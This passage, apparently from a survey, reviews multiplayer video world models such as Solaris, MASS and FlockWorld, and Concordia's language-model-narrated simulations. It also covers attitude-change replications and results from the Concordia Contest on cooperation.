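$$p_\theta(x^{1:T} \mid a) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x^t \mid x^{<t}, a^{<t}), \qquad x^t = (x_1^t, x_2^t), \quad a^t = (a_1^t, a_2^t)$$

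Unlike the transition function of a coded world, this formula contains no state, so the model has to rely on past frames instead. If neither player has looked at a tunnel for a while, the model's input may no longer show that the tunnel exists.

When two players share a world, their views must agree. If player A places a block in front of player B, the block has to appear in both views at the same moment, each from the right angle. A separate model for B's view could not do this reliably because it would never receive A's actions, so Solaris generates both views together. The two views can still agree and both be wrong, for example if each shows the block one square too far to the left.

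### Two bots and two cameras

Training such a model requires synchronised video from both players and accurately timed records of their actions. Savva and colleagues found no public tool that produced this for Minecraft, so they built one. They scripted bots with Mineflayer, a library that can control a Minecraft character but does not render images. For each scripted bot, a "camera bot" in the official game client copied its position and movements and filmed what it would have seen.

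The 14 scripts cover building, fighting, moving and mining. In one, a bot digs for ore while the other follows and places torches. In another, each bot builds a tower, then they connect the towers with a bridge and meet. The system recorded 9,240 episodes, most of them between 6 and 26 seconds long, for a total of about 88 hours of play from each side. The recordings show plenty of joint work but no social dilemma, because the script determines in advance whether the bots help each other.

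### Adapting a single-player model

The training had four stages:

1. The researchers started from Matrix-Game 2.0, a single-player video model that responds only to walking and turning. They trained it on more than 2,000 hours of human Minecraft play to add the game's other actions.
2. They continued with the two-player recordings. The network divides video into small patches, and in certain layers a patch from one player's view can now draw on patches from the other's. A learned label marks whose view a patch belongs to. Each player's actions still enter only through that player's own view, so news of a placed block has to travel from there to the other view.
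3. Until then, the network could use later frames when generating earlier ones, which is impossible in live play. This stage restricted it to the past, with direct access to only the latest 24 frames, or 1.2 seconds.
4. Finally, they trained the model on video that it had generated itself, so that it learned to continue from slightly faulty frames.

### Five tests

Savva and colleagues tested the model on kinds of episode absent from its training data. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged the results. On footage from the real game, this judge gave the expected answers in 93% to 100% of episodes. The last column of the table gives results for an alternative design that merges the two players' frames into one input.

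| Test | What the players do | What the judge checks | Solaris | Merged frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | One moves or turns while the other stands still | The moving player appears in the right place | 68.2% | 77.1% |
| Grounding | One turns away and back while the other watches | The watcher disappears from view and reappears | 62.5% | 53.1% |
| Memory | Both turn away and back | Each player disappears from the other's view and reappears | 37.5% | 37.5% |
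| Building | One builds a simple shape while the other watches | The watcher sees a structure | 20.8% | 0% |
| Consistency | Both turn 90 degrees, to the same side or to opposite sides | The views match only if both turned to the same side | 71.4% | 49.5% |

The building test is the most direct check that one player's blocks appear in the other's view, and Solaris passed it in about one episode in five. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had only 32 episodes, so Solaris passed about seven.

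The consistency score overstates how often the views match. If turns to the same side and turns to different sides are equally common, a model whose views never match gets 50%, which is about what the merged-frame design scored. A score of 71.4% could then mean that the scenery matched in only 43% of the turns to the same side.

The score is 25 points lower in the memory test, where neither player is looking at the other, than in the grounding test, where the watcher's recent frames still show where the other player is. Savva and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that once the players lose sight of each other, their two worlds begin to diverge.

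The researchers also trained a version that differed from the final model only in a technical detail of the fourth stage. It scored higher on movement (78.6%), grounding (72.9%) and memory (49.0%), and about the same on consistency. But its pictures were further from real Minecraft frames in every test, and it did slightly worse on building. The researchers chose the better-looking version, which makes more sense for a video generator than for an environment in which actions should have the right effects.

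### More than two players

Solaris learns a separate label for each player, so a third player would need a label that the network has never trained with. The labels also let the network treat player 1 differently from player 2, though the two have the same abilities. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Gamma-World*, replace them with fixed positions at equal distances from one another. Four players numbered along a line would not be interchangeable, because 1 is closer to 2 than to 4. The corners of a regular tetrahedron avoid this. In general, $V$ players occupy the corners $s_1, \dots, s_V$ of a regular simplex, the same shape in more dimensions, with

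$$\lVert s_v \rVert = 1, \qquad \lVert s_v - s_{v'} \rVert^2 = \frac{2V}{V-1} \quad \text{for every pair } v \neq v'$$

For four players, the squared distance between any two corners is 8/3. Liu and colleagues trained the network with two players at a time, assigned at random to two of the four corners. Training therefore covered all four corners, but never more than two at once.

Gamma-World also changes how the views exchange information. In Solaris, every patch can draw on every patch in the other view, so the computation required grows with the square of the number of players. In Gamma-World, the views exchange information only through a few shared "hub" tokens (small bundles of numbers that the network can read and update), so the computation grows in proportion to the number of players.

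Gamma-World's video was much closer to real footage on Solaris's five kinds of test. On the building test, the standard distance between generated and real frames fell from 71.0 to 32.1. But that distance compares the statistics of many images, and Liu and colleagues did not report how often a watcher saw the finished structure. Part of the improvement may come from the different pretrained model they started with. In a more controlled comparison, replacing learned labels with the simplex reduced a similar distance for video clips from 256.3 to 228.5.

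The four-player tests are weaker evidence. The model produced four synchronised views without further training, but Liu and colleagues show only examples and give no score. This version cannot handle more than four players because it has only four corners.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multics*, object that a single hub mixes information from unrelated events. Their model groups players by the recent positions and directions of their cameras. Information passes directly between players in the same group and through shared tokens between groups. They trained the model on Counter-Strike 2, a shooting game with ten players per match. A version trained on four players' views could also generate six, eight or ten. For four and six players, they report better results than with the Solaris and Gamma-World designs, which they rebuilt with the same base model and data.

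Grouping players by what they see suits a gunfight but might work badly in some social dilemmas. In Clean Up, players at the river affect how many apples grow in the orchard, even when the harvesters cannot see them. A model that grouped players this way would have to pass that influence through the few tokens that all groups share.

### Rocket League and rare actions

*MIRA* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, 2026) models Rocket League, a game in which cars knock a ball into a goal. Its model generates the views of four players, two on each side, at 20 frames per second on a single graphics processor. Picture quality held steady for five minutes, the longest period measured, although the network uses only a two-second window. This is easier in Rocket League than in Minecraft because the score and the clock are part of the picture.

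The training data consist of 10,000 hours of matches in which copies of one bot, Nexto, drove all four cars. During training, the researchers sometimes withheld a player's actions, so the model learned to drive that car itself. A person can therefore play with three cars that the model controls. Those cars imitate Nexto, so here too the partners' habits have become part of the learned world.

Hu and colleagues also measured whether the model obeys the controls. They trained a second network to detect key presses from video, and compared its average precision (AP) on generated video with its precision on real video that had gone through the same compression:

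$$\text{ARR}(a) = \frac{\text{AP}_{\text{generated}}(a)}{\text{AP}_{\text{real, compressed}}(a)}$$

A value of 1 means that action $a$ is as recognisable in the generated video as in the real one. Across several models, this measure ranked controllability almost exactly as human judges did.

In a single-player version of the model, the score for following the controls was close to 1 for common actions but lower for the rarest ones, such as reversing and rolling in the air. Across the nine controls, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of the action's frequency was 0.82. Image quality stopped improving much earlier in training than the control score did. When the researchers increased the amount of data, image quality also soon levelled off, while the control score kept rising. Good image quality is therefore weak evidence that unusual actions will have the right effect.

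### MASS: a state that every view shares

The models described so far store the world only in video or in a compressed form of it. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MASS*, borrow a solution from online games, in which a server keeps one official record of the world and each player's computer draws its own view. MASS uses a neural network for each job:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = F_\theta(\hat{s}_t, a_t, e_t), \qquad \hat{o}_t^{\,i} = R_\phi(P_i(\hat{s}_t))$$

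The first network, $F_\theta$, predicts the next state from the current state, all the players' actions $a_t$, and random external events $e_t$. $P_i$ then selects the part of the state that player $i$'s camera covers, and the second network, $R_\phi$, draws it.

Cai and colleagues call the state authoritative because every player's view must follow it, even when the prediction is wrong. For the game Snake, the state lists each snake's body and heading, whether it is alive, and the position of every piece of food. People have to declare these fields in advance, but the network learns the rules for moving, eating and dying from recorded games.

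The table compares MASS with two video-based methods over 128 steps of Snake. One predicts each player's video separately. The other, MultiWorld, is an existing multiplayer model that Cai and colleagues retrained on the same data. A separate program read the game state from the generated frames.

| Measure (0 to 1) | MASS | Separate videos | MultiWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall recovery of the state | 0.764 | 0.128 | 0.067 |
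| Number of objects | 0.234 | 0.141 | 0.006 |
| Positions | 0.355 | 0.286 | 0.250 |
| Events | 0.552 | 0.542 | 0.065 |
| Disagreement between views (lower is better) | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 |

The zero in the last row follows from the design, since all the views come from one state. It confirms that the drawing network adds no contradictions, but the state itself could still be wrong. MASS hardly beat separate videos on events, which matter most for studying how players affect one another. Its figures for positions and numbers of objects are also low for a game as simple as Snake.

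To test interrupted connections, Cai and colleagues let a player's computer predict the world alone for up to eight steps. The visible objects matched the server's state perfectly when the computer received every player's actions, but agreement fell to 0.815 after one step and 0.429 after eight when it received only its own player's actions.

In the largest demonstration, MASS ran a world of 1,024 snakes for 10,000 steps. The decoder can output only values that the declared fields permit, so the states would stay well-formed even if the predictions were wrong, which makes the long run less impressive. The network also did not have to predict where new food appeared, because the researchers supplied that from recordings of the real game.

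### FlockWorld: a crowd with known rules

*FlockWorld* (Koksal, Wang and Ustun, 2026) tests a video model against a world with a few short rules. One hundred simulated birds, or "boids", move around a square arena. Each boid reacts only to neighbours within 25 pixels, turning towards their average direction, moving towards their centre and avoiding collisions. Between 2 and 30 of the boids serve as observers, each with its own small view of the arena.

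The model, adapted from Solaris, receives a brief opening clip of real video and the observers' recorded accelerations. It then generates the next ten seconds of all their views together. Koksal and colleagues measured the share of visible boids that the model drew in the right place and compared it with the share for a single-view model, which generated each observer's video independently.

| Observers | Correctly placed, views generated together | Correctly placed, views generated separately | Boids drawn per frame, together | Boids drawn per frame, separately |
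|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.7% | 20.1% | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 27.0% | 19.7% | 22.0 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 31.8% | 18.7% | 18.5 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 27.4% | 19.0% | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 28.1% | 19.5% | 18.3 | 7.6 |
| 30 | 26.5% | 19.2% | 7.7 | 7.4 |

The fair comparisons are those with 10 and 30 observers, where joint generation placed more of the boids correctly, by about 8 percentage points with 10 observers and about 7 with 30. With two observers, its advantage was no larger than the variation between episodes. With 5, 8 and 20 observers, the joint model drew roughly four times as many boids as the five or so in a real view, which puts more of them in the right place by luck.

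Accuracy shows no clear trend as the number of observers grows. Every version trained for 48 hours, in which the model for five observers made 170 passes through its data and the model for 30 made only 18. Having fewer passes may have offset any benefit from more views.

Some of the errors behind the low score of about 27% are unavoidable. Each view covers about 3% of the arena, so ten observers see less than a third of it, and boids keep flying in from places that none of them has seen. Real footage put through the same compression scores about 96.5%, but that figure reflects only the losses from compressing the video and detecting the boids. How well a perfect predictor could do with the same limited information is unknown.

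FlockWorld also shows that agreement between views can improve without better predictions. In a separate experiment with ten observers, Koksal and colleagues added noise to the earlier frames during training, so that the model learned to handle imperfect input. When two observers saw each other in the generated video, the average disagreement between their views about their relative position fell from 62 pixels to 14. The share of correctly placed boids did not rise (28.5% before and 26.7% after). In another version, observers saw each other about as often as in real footage, but the model drew 23 boids per frame.

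### What a study of cooperation would need

Suppose researchers trained a video model on recordings of Commons Harvest, in which a patch of apples never regrows once players have eaten the last one. If the recorded players were careful, the data would contain few empty patches, and the model might draw new apples in an empty patch because apples usually regrow in the recordings. Overharvesting would then do no lasting harm, and a study in that world could reach the wrong conclusion about the agents. A score for visual quality would probably not reveal the error, since a patch with apples looks normal.

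Solaris also keeps no lasting record of the apple patch, which is a problem because apples may grow back while players look elsewhere. A system like MASS could store every apple, but the experiments with Snake took new food from recordings. Recordings would not work in Commons Harvest, where regrowth depends on how many apples the current players have left unpicked.

A study also needs a score for each agent. Solaris and Gamma-World output pictures and no rewards, so another program would have to work out from the video which agent ate what. The Rocket League model draws a scoreboard, but the number on it is also a prediction. With MASS, researchers could calculate a score, such as the length of each snake, from the predicted state, but the score would be only as accurate as that state.

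Researchers have trained cooperating agents inside learned worlds with CoDreamer and MATWM, but those systems predict compact codes for the agents' own use. None of the papers on Solaris, Gamma-World, Multics, MIRA, MASS and FlockWorld reports an experiment that trains agents to cooperate inside the generated world or tests their cooperation there. Savva and colleagues list multi-agent policy training as one future use of their data-collection system, and Hu and colleagues name multi-agent training as a reason to build models like theirs.

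Anyone who tries this with Minecraft or Rocket League can check the trained agents in the original game, as Toledo and Prorok did with Melting Pot. This check would be impossible for a world that exists only as recordings, so agents that had learned to exploit the model's mistakes could look like good cooperators.

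## Concordia: a language model that narrates the world

A narrated world needs no recordings, because a language model's training text already includes a great deal about shops, customers and debts, and researchers can use the model to predict what would happen in a village bakery. *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) did this on a small scale in a simulated town whose inhabitants also ran on a language model. Ordinary code stored the map, and the language model determined how objects changed when somebody used them. If a character began to cook, for example, the code supplied the stove's location and the model generated its new state.

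Concordia, which Google DeepMind released later that year, leaves much more of the world to the model. It kept the town's memory design, which stores each character's experiences as pieces of text and retrieves only the relevant ones, because the full list would not fit in the model's input. Vezhnevets and colleagues cite the town as a case of emergence, since news spread among its inhabitants although nobody had programmed it to.

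### One step of the simulation

In the first version of Concordia, the game master deals with the players one at a time, in random order. Both the game master and the players consist largely of components, small parts of the program that each describe one aspect of the situation in words. Suppose it is the turn of Ana, who lives in a village with a bakery.

1. The game master updates its components and sends Ana an observation. Each component controls what she learns from it. The one for locations tells her where she is, but not where the others are.
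2. Ana's program stores the observation in her memory. Her own components then write short texts about matters such as who she is, what she is planning and what has just happened.
3. The program joins these texts into a prompt and asks the language model what Ana would do. The answer might be "Ana buys a loaf of bread".
4. The game master passes this attempt to its components, which can react before anything has happened. It then combines their texts with the attempt, reasons in writing, and produces an event statement, a sentence that records what actually happened, such as "Ana asks for a loaf, but the baker has sold out".
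5. The game master adds the event statement to its memory, and its components update again. Those that hold grounded variables change their numbers at this point.
6. Players who would have noticed the event receive an observation of it.
7. If any component reports that the episode is over, the simulation stops. Otherwise the next player has a turn.

A component that uses the language model gets its new text from

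$$z^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^i(\mathbf{z}_t, \mathbf{m}_t))$$

where $\mathbf{m}_t$ is the long-term memory, $\mathbf{z}_t$ contains the current texts of all the components, and $f^i$ builds the question for component $i$. The same equation serves the players and the game master. A detail that is in memory but in none of the texts has no effect on the next decision, so the choice of components determines what a character or a narrator can take into account. A component may also run on code. Vezhnevets and colleagues give the example of a hunger component that counts the calories an agent has eaten.

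Concordia agents don't need a reward. A typical one uses a language model to answer what kind of situation this is, what kind of person it is, and what such a person does in such a situation. Cooperation therefore means something different than in Melting Pot, where an agent leaves apples on the tree if restraint earned it more reward in training. A Concordia agent may leave them because its language model was trained on text about considerate neighbours. The experimenter also doesn't have to specify payoffs in advance, which helps when nobody knows how individual choices combine. But without payoffs, the experimenter can't calculate the best response the way Huynh and colleagues did for their catastrophe game.

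### A loaf that costs too much

Suppose Ana has two coins and a loaf costs three. If the designer doesn't use code to track money, both facts exist only as sentences in the game master's memory. Ana's agent writes "Ana buys a loaf of bread", which already sounds like a completed purchase. The game master might then write that the baker turns her away, that he lets her pay the rest tomorrow, or that she pays in full and leaves with the bread. All three sound plausible, but the last contradicts the fact that Ana has only two coins.

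If the narrator chooses the last one, its memory will contain one sentence in which Ana has two coins and another in which she paid three. A later prompt may include either sentence or both, and the narrator may then give Ana no money, two coins, or any other amount that fits the story. Even if such errors are rare, a long run is likely to contain at least one. If the narrator overlooked a shortage in 5% of such purchases, the chance of at least one impossible sale in 20 would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The 5% is an assumption, but benchmarks such as EnvSimBench measure errors of this kind.

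When money is a grounded variable, a component stores the number 2 in Python and puts "Ana has 2 coins" into the narrator's prompt every turn. The narrator no longer has to track the amount, but three things can still go wrong.

First, something has to turn a sentence into a number. If the event statement is "Ana pays for the bread", a language model may have to work out that her balance falls by three. A designer can avoid this by writing a price list in code.

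Second, the check has to run before the game master writes the event. If a component subtracts three coins only afterwards, Ana would have −1 coins, but the sentence about the successful purchase is already in memory. A component that runs when Ana attempts the purchase can add "Ana cannot afford the loaf" to the prompt. The narrator will probably follow this, but only code that overrides the narrator can guarantee it. Concordia doesn't impose any particular check. Vezhnevets and colleagues write that the game master would "perhaps" stop agents from spending more than they have, so the designer of each experiment has to decide whether and how to enforce this.

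Third, if only one quantity is grounded, the narrator's text still determines the others. The ledger may correctly show that Ana still has two coins while the narrator lets her eat the loaf. Preventing this requires a variable for bread as well, and another for the baker's takings if they matter to the study. One example released with Concordia, in which agents buy and trade magic beans, has an inventory component for this purpose.

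The library's simulated smartphones are its most fully grounded feature. If Alice's agent writes that she schedules a meeting with Bob, a second game master takes over for as long as she uses the phone. It asks the language model which app and function she means and what to enter, then runs that function as ordinary code, which updates the calendar. Vezhnevets and colleagues also describe a version with no calendar program. That version only records that Alice used the app, so Bob can't receive her invitation.

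The same method of handing over control can add detail where a study needs it. In a simulated fishing village, the main game master might advance time an hour at a time and start a second game master, which advances in shorter steps, whenever somebody goes fishing. When the trip ends, the second game master returns its memories to the first.

### Version 2

Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia*, which reproduces the release notes, dates version 2.0.0 to 4 July 2025. In the first version, the game master was a different kind of object from the agents, although its internal workings were similar. In version 2, agents and game masters are both entities, and an entity is only a named container for components. Many components can supply context, but each entity has exactly one acting component, which decides what the entity does.

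A researcher can therefore rebuild the narrator from components, just as they can a player. Vezhnevets and colleagues note that an entity can also represent a company or a court, with components for its accounts or proceedings. Researchers can start from ready-made sets of components, called prefabs.

A separate engine now determines who acts when. The choice can affect the outcome, as it would if Ana and her neighbour Bo both wanted the last loaf:

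- With the **sequential** engine, they act in turn, in an order that is set beforehand or chosen by the game master. If Ana comes first, she can take the loaf before Bo has spoken. This engine suits conversation and haggling.
- With the **simultaneous** engine, both state their attempts before the game master decides what happens. It then has to settle the conflict openly, for example by lot or by letting the baker choose. Markets with sealed orders work like this.
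- With the **asynchronous** engine, each acts whenever they like, as people do on social media.

The first version had only two kinds of turn: the clock advanced either after each player acted or after everyone had acted. In both, the game master went through the players in order. An option to process all turns at once made simulations much faster but often led to inconsistencies. For example, Ana and Bo might both have gone home with the last loaf. According to the documentation, users turned this option on at their own risk.

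Version 2 also made clocks optional. A negotiation may need only a sequence of offers, while a study of how quickly a rumour spreads needs some measure of time.

### Three purposes

In 2025, Vezhnevets and colleagues divided Concordia's users by what they want from a scenario. They adapted the scheme from Ron Edwards's essay on tabletop games, in which he grouped players by whether they want a fair challenge, a good story or a consistent miniature world.

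The **evaluationist** wants to know which AI system does better. Every system should face the same difficulty, and a score should show how well it coped, as in the 2024 Concordia Contest. In the bakery, Ana should lack exactly one coin each time, and the baker should respond to the same offer in the same way. If he gives one agent free bread on a whim, the agents' scores can't be compared fairly.

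The **dramatist** wants a good story, and a baker who always gives the same answer would soon be dull. The baker might give Ana the loaf because she reminds him of his daughter, or accuse her of theft in front of the whole village. The designer can also tell the villain, but not the hero, what will happen in the third act.

The **simulationist** wants to model how people or institutions behave, so the right response depends on how often village bakers actually give credit, and to whom. An unfair or boring result is fine if that is what would happen.

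Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that a single scenario cannot serve all three purposes equally well, because a rule that helps with one can harm another. The library can serve all three, just as a general game engine can run both a shooter and a puzzle game. They support the claimed trade-off with analogies and examples but have not measured it. The bakery example suggests they are right, because a baker who is predictable enough for evaluation is often too predictable for drama. The purposes can still overlap, since a test of negotiators may also need realistic customers.

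They treat producing training data as an aim that can fall under any of the three, since the data must suit some purpose. Stories for training a writing model would come from a differently designed world than records of economic behaviour for training a forecasting model.

### Reproducing laboratory experiments

Psychology experiments are demanding to simulate because their procedures are strict and there are published results to compare with. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) used Concordia to recreate three experiments first published between 1956 and 1975. All three concern how people's attitudes shift after they do, or commit to, something that conflicts with their views.

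- **Item rating:** A participant rates three products, chooses one of two to take home, and rates them all again. People tend to raise their rating of the chosen product more if the choice was hard.
- **Boring task:** A participant turns pegs on a board and then tells the next person that it was enjoyable. In the original, participants who received $1 for this later rated the task more highly than those who received $20. The simulation uses $5 and $200.
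- **Worm:** The experimenter tells a participant to eat a dead earthworm after a ten-minute wait, then apologises for a mistake and offers the option of measuring it instead. In the original, 80% chose to eat it anyway. When participants knew from the start that they could choose, nobody did.

Three theories offer explanations, and Matyas and colleagues turned each into an agent. In Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people find conflict between their thoughts unpleasant, so they change one of them. The Festinger agent lists its current attitudes and beliefs and looks for contradictions with its behaviour. If it finds a serious one, it proposes three ways to resolve it and stores the most plausible as a new thought. In the paper's example, a participant called Priya decides that $5 is a reasonable payment for a quick favour. The Aronson agent reacts only to conflicts that threaten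 its view of itself as moral or competent. The Bem agent infers its attitudes from what it has done, using the three questions about person and situation, and has no step for detecting conflict. A fourth, minimal agent has no added theory.

All four ran on Gemma 2, with 50 runs per condition. The first two rows of results show how much the rating of the chosen product rose. The next three show how enjoyable the participants found the peg task, on a scale from −5 to 5.

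| | Original | Festinger | Aronson | Bem | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard choice | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| Easy choice | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.29 | −0.50 | 0.02 |
| Peg task, small payment | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Peg task, large payment | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| Peg task, no payment | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ate the worm after being told to | 80% | 60% | 78% | 86% | 0% |
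| Ate the worm with a free choice | 0% | 22% | 20% | 8% | 0% |

The three agents with a theory reproduce the direction of every main effect, but not its size. The difference in ratings between small and large payments was 1.40 points in the original and between 0.38 and 0.96 in the simulations. The minimal agent shows none of the expected patterns. It did rate the peg task clearly higher when it had received money, so Matyas and colleagues' claim that it showed no attitude change in any condition is too strong.

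Unlike in a laboratory experiment, the researchers could ask an agent the survey questions at every step without leaving any trace in its memory, so the questions could not affect what happened next.

### What the researchers had to fix

The early runs had problems that the original experimenters probably never faced. Agents objected to products over surveillance or capitalism, so the experimenter character now defines desirability as "net usefulness". The agents also distrusted the companies behind the study, so the researchers gave every participant a memory of finding the experimenter trustworthy and having no ethical concerns.

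Agents enjoyed the boring task by treating the pegs as a meditation exercise. The researchers made three changes to stop this, including planting a memory that the task was tedious. Many agents also helped the experimenter out of sympathy, whatever the payment, so the researchers repeatedly stressed how small or large the sum was. In the worm task, some agents worried about animal welfare or research ethics, and others saw insects as a sensible source of protein. Part of the trouble was that all the agents started the day in a library, which made them think like academics, so the researchers instead let each agent start in a place that suited its character.

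Another test asked participants to write about a personal value before the experiment, which weakens the attitude change in people. At first, this strengthened the change in the agents. It weakened the change only after the other fixes were in place. For the Festinger and Bem agents, the value also had to be relevant to the task, so the researchers chose it for them.

Only part of this constraint applies to the game master, which plays Bob, the next participant, with instructions to be pleasantly surprised and to mention a friend who found the task boring. Most of the control comes from scripted scenes, which set the place, time and main events, and from memories inserted directly into the agents. The agreement to deceive Bob is one of these memories, so the agents never get the chance to refuse.

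The planted text also accounts for part of the effect. In the $5 condition, it states that the participant agreed even though the sum was small, which practically gives the agent the contradiction it is supposed to detect. The $200 version has no such clause. The Festinger agent's prompt also explains that people usually rationalise what they have done and seldom reverse it.

Matyas and colleagues report that they adjusted the three agents until each reproduced the known effects, so the match can't count as a successful prediction. Vezhnevets and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the best evidence that a simulation applies to people comes from tests on new data that could not have influenced the model's design, and the match falls short of that standard. The main results also don't favour any of the three theories, since all three agents passed. Matyas and colleagues claim only that these mechanisms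 are sufficient to produce the patterns under the stated conditions. They say they still need to vary the wording and remove reasoning steps to see how stable the results are.

The minimal agent's failure is some evidence that the added reasoning matters, because the scripted scenes did not produce the effects by themselves. The comparison is limited, though, because the researchers tuned the other three agents and used the minimal one only as a baseline.

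The list of repairs may be more useful than the table of results. Matyas and colleagues take the repairs as evidence that the original effects depended on unstated features of mid-century laboratories, such as trust in the experimenter and acceptance of dull work. That is a reasonable hypothesis to test with people. But an agent's meditating over a pegboard is mainly evidence of how Gemma 2 continues such a story, and another model might need different repairs.

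### The cost of writing a scenario

Supporters of narrated worlds often present them as easy to build. Announcing version 2, Vezhnevets and Leibo (2025) wrote that users can set up complex scenarios by combining reusable components, without having to write new code. United Nations University gives much less encouraging figures in the documentation for its Concordia Simulation Builder, a web form for creating scenarios:

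| Kind of scenario | Lines of Python |
|---|---|
| Standard examples with two to four agents and ready-made parts | 1,100 to 1,300 |
| Examples with custom game masters and payoffs | up to 1,600 |
| Research scenarios with large sets of personas | over 7,000 |

The university has an interest in reporting high line counts, because they make the form that replaces the code look more useful. It also doesn't explain how it counted, for instance whether it included long character descriptions. Still, 1,100 lines is a lot for a conversation between a few agents. The row of squares with an apple would take a few dozen lines, and the fish stock in GovSim follows a single equation.

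Line counts are not a fair comparison, however. According to the documentation, the Python code also has to connect to a language model, handle timeouts, configure the agents and extract results from the logs. A coded world for language-model agents needs much of this too. The narrator removes the need to write rules for everything an agent might try. If Ana decides to beg for the loaf, barter for it or steal it, the game master can respond, whereas a coded bakery would need a rule for each action. For a world with that much variety, 1,600 lines may be little code, given that Leibo and colleagues compared making a new Melting Pot world to writing a computer game.

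The Builder partly supports the claim. It offers 38 templates and 15 kinds of game master, and the university reports that five of Google DeepMind's own examples now run in it without the user writing any Python. So the thousand lines are mostly needed for the first scenario of its kind, and a variation may take only a few sentences. The form also has limits. One feature recovers the history of a grounded variable after a run by having a language model read the logs. This is convenient for analysis, but a balance reconstructed after the run could not have stopped Ana from overspending.

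Narrated worlds are also slow to run. In a hypothetical run with five agents, each agent's turn might take four calls to the language model for its components and one for its action. The game master might need ten more: five for its own components, one for the event and four to inform the other players. That makes 15 calls per turn, 75 per round and 1,500 for 20 rounds. At about five seconds per call, one after another, the run would take about two hours. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) mentions a two-hour run of 20 steps as the kind that users would not want to restart after a crash. By default, the Builder treats a run as stuck only after ten minutes without a completed step. Hide-and-seek needed hundreds of millions of games, which would be infeasible at this speed.

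Matyas and colleagues also had to read what their agents did, notice that a participant was enjoying the pegs, and rewrite the scene until the participant no longer enjoyed them. The line count and running time don't include this work. A designer who wants only a good story can skip most of it, but in a scientific study it may well take the most effort, and it might have to be repeated whenever a new language model replaces the old one.

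## The Concordia Contest: cooperation with unfamiliar partners

In late 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and several universities ran a contest at NeurIPS to test how well language-model agents cooperate with strangers in a narrated world. Smith and colleagues published the results at the same conference a year later. The contest took its protocol from Melting Pot but replaced the grid and its rules with a game master.

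### Five dilemmas

| Substrate | Situation | Temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose a pub for the evening, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Insist on one's own favourite |
| Haggling | Two to four merchants in a town called Fruitville negotiate the price of fruit | Hold out for a better price and lose the deal |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike, and the boss raises wages only if enough of them do | Earn the day's wage while the others strike |
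| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to satisfy their own villagers | Agree to the alliance and leave the costs to the other village |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then commit to a move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt | Depends on the game |

Haggling is the simplest to work through. The seller's agent writes an offer in plain English, the game master turns it into an event that the buyer observes, and the buyer's agent replies. This goes on for several rounds. Smith and colleagues do not print the payoff formula, but in a standard bargaining game, a seller who paid $c$ for an apple and a buyer who can resell it for $v$ would earn, at price $p$,

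$$u_{\text{seller}} = p - c, \qquad u_{\text{buyer}} = v - p$$

and nothing without a deal. If $c = 1$ and $v = 3$, a deal creates 2 coins of gain, and the price only decides who gets them. At a price of 2, each merchant gains 1. At 2.75, the seller gains 1.75 and the buyer 0.25. If the seller paid 2 and the buyer can resell for only 1.50, no price helps both, and the right move is to walk away.

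Code can do this arithmetic easily, but something first has to determine from the story whether there was a deal and at what price. In the contest, a language model read the outcomes the game master generated and scored each agent. Each scenario also had a theoretical minimum and maximum, so the scores were probably based on a fixed payoff rule.

One published transcript shows how much can depend on the text. A seller called Maeve says she paid two coins each for her bruised apples, offers them for one and a half, and then drops to one and a quarter. If she really paid two coins, she would lose three-quarters of a coin on every apple. But she may be bluffing, or the language model may have made up the cost. Another language model, which summarised the run for the researchers, praised her adaptability and cooperative intent.

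### Majority and minority

As in Melting Pot, the agents under test are in the majority in resident mode and in the minority in visitor mode. Suppose there are four workers and the boss gives in if three strike. In resident mode, three workers run the tested agent, so they can win without the fourth, as long as they trust one another and a strike-breaker doesn't discourage them. In visitor mode, only one worker runs the tested agent. It has to find out from conversation whether the other three will strike, because striking alone would only cost it a day's wage. Resident mode tests whether an agent's cooperation is stable, and visitor mode tests whether it can recognise the others' conventions and adapt to them.

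The background players followed familiar human patterns, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only if others do. To test whether the agents could protect themselves, some scenarios in the final evaluation included partners who offered no real chance to cooperate. Copies of the same agent had different life histories, personalities and social positions, which the entrants did not know in advance.

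The program that won the earlier Melting Pot contest did well partly by recognising copies of itself. Two teams tried something similar here. Secret AIgent had a mechanism to detect clones, and Sherlock looked for "colluders" and changed its strategy if it found them. They came 20th and 23rd in the main ranking of 26 agents.

### The entries

The contest attracted 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered a final agent. All the agents ran on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with a cap on calls per step. During development, teams could test one version a day on public scenarios. The organisers then evaluated the final agents on 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. These used the same five substrates, and so the same kinds of dilemma, but with different places, times, numbers of players and partners.

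The winning agent, taehun_cgcal, looked for common ground with the other players while also considering its own expected profit. The runner-up, fluffyagent, inferred a model of the world and the other agents, then asked the language model to reason about it as a trusted adviser would. The third-place agent gave each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the one with the smallest expected loss.

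### What a score of 0.426 means

Smith and colleagues rescaled every score so that 0 is the scenario's theoretical minimum and 1 the maximum. The average agent scored 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. The average was close to 0.9 in one scenario but much lower in most.

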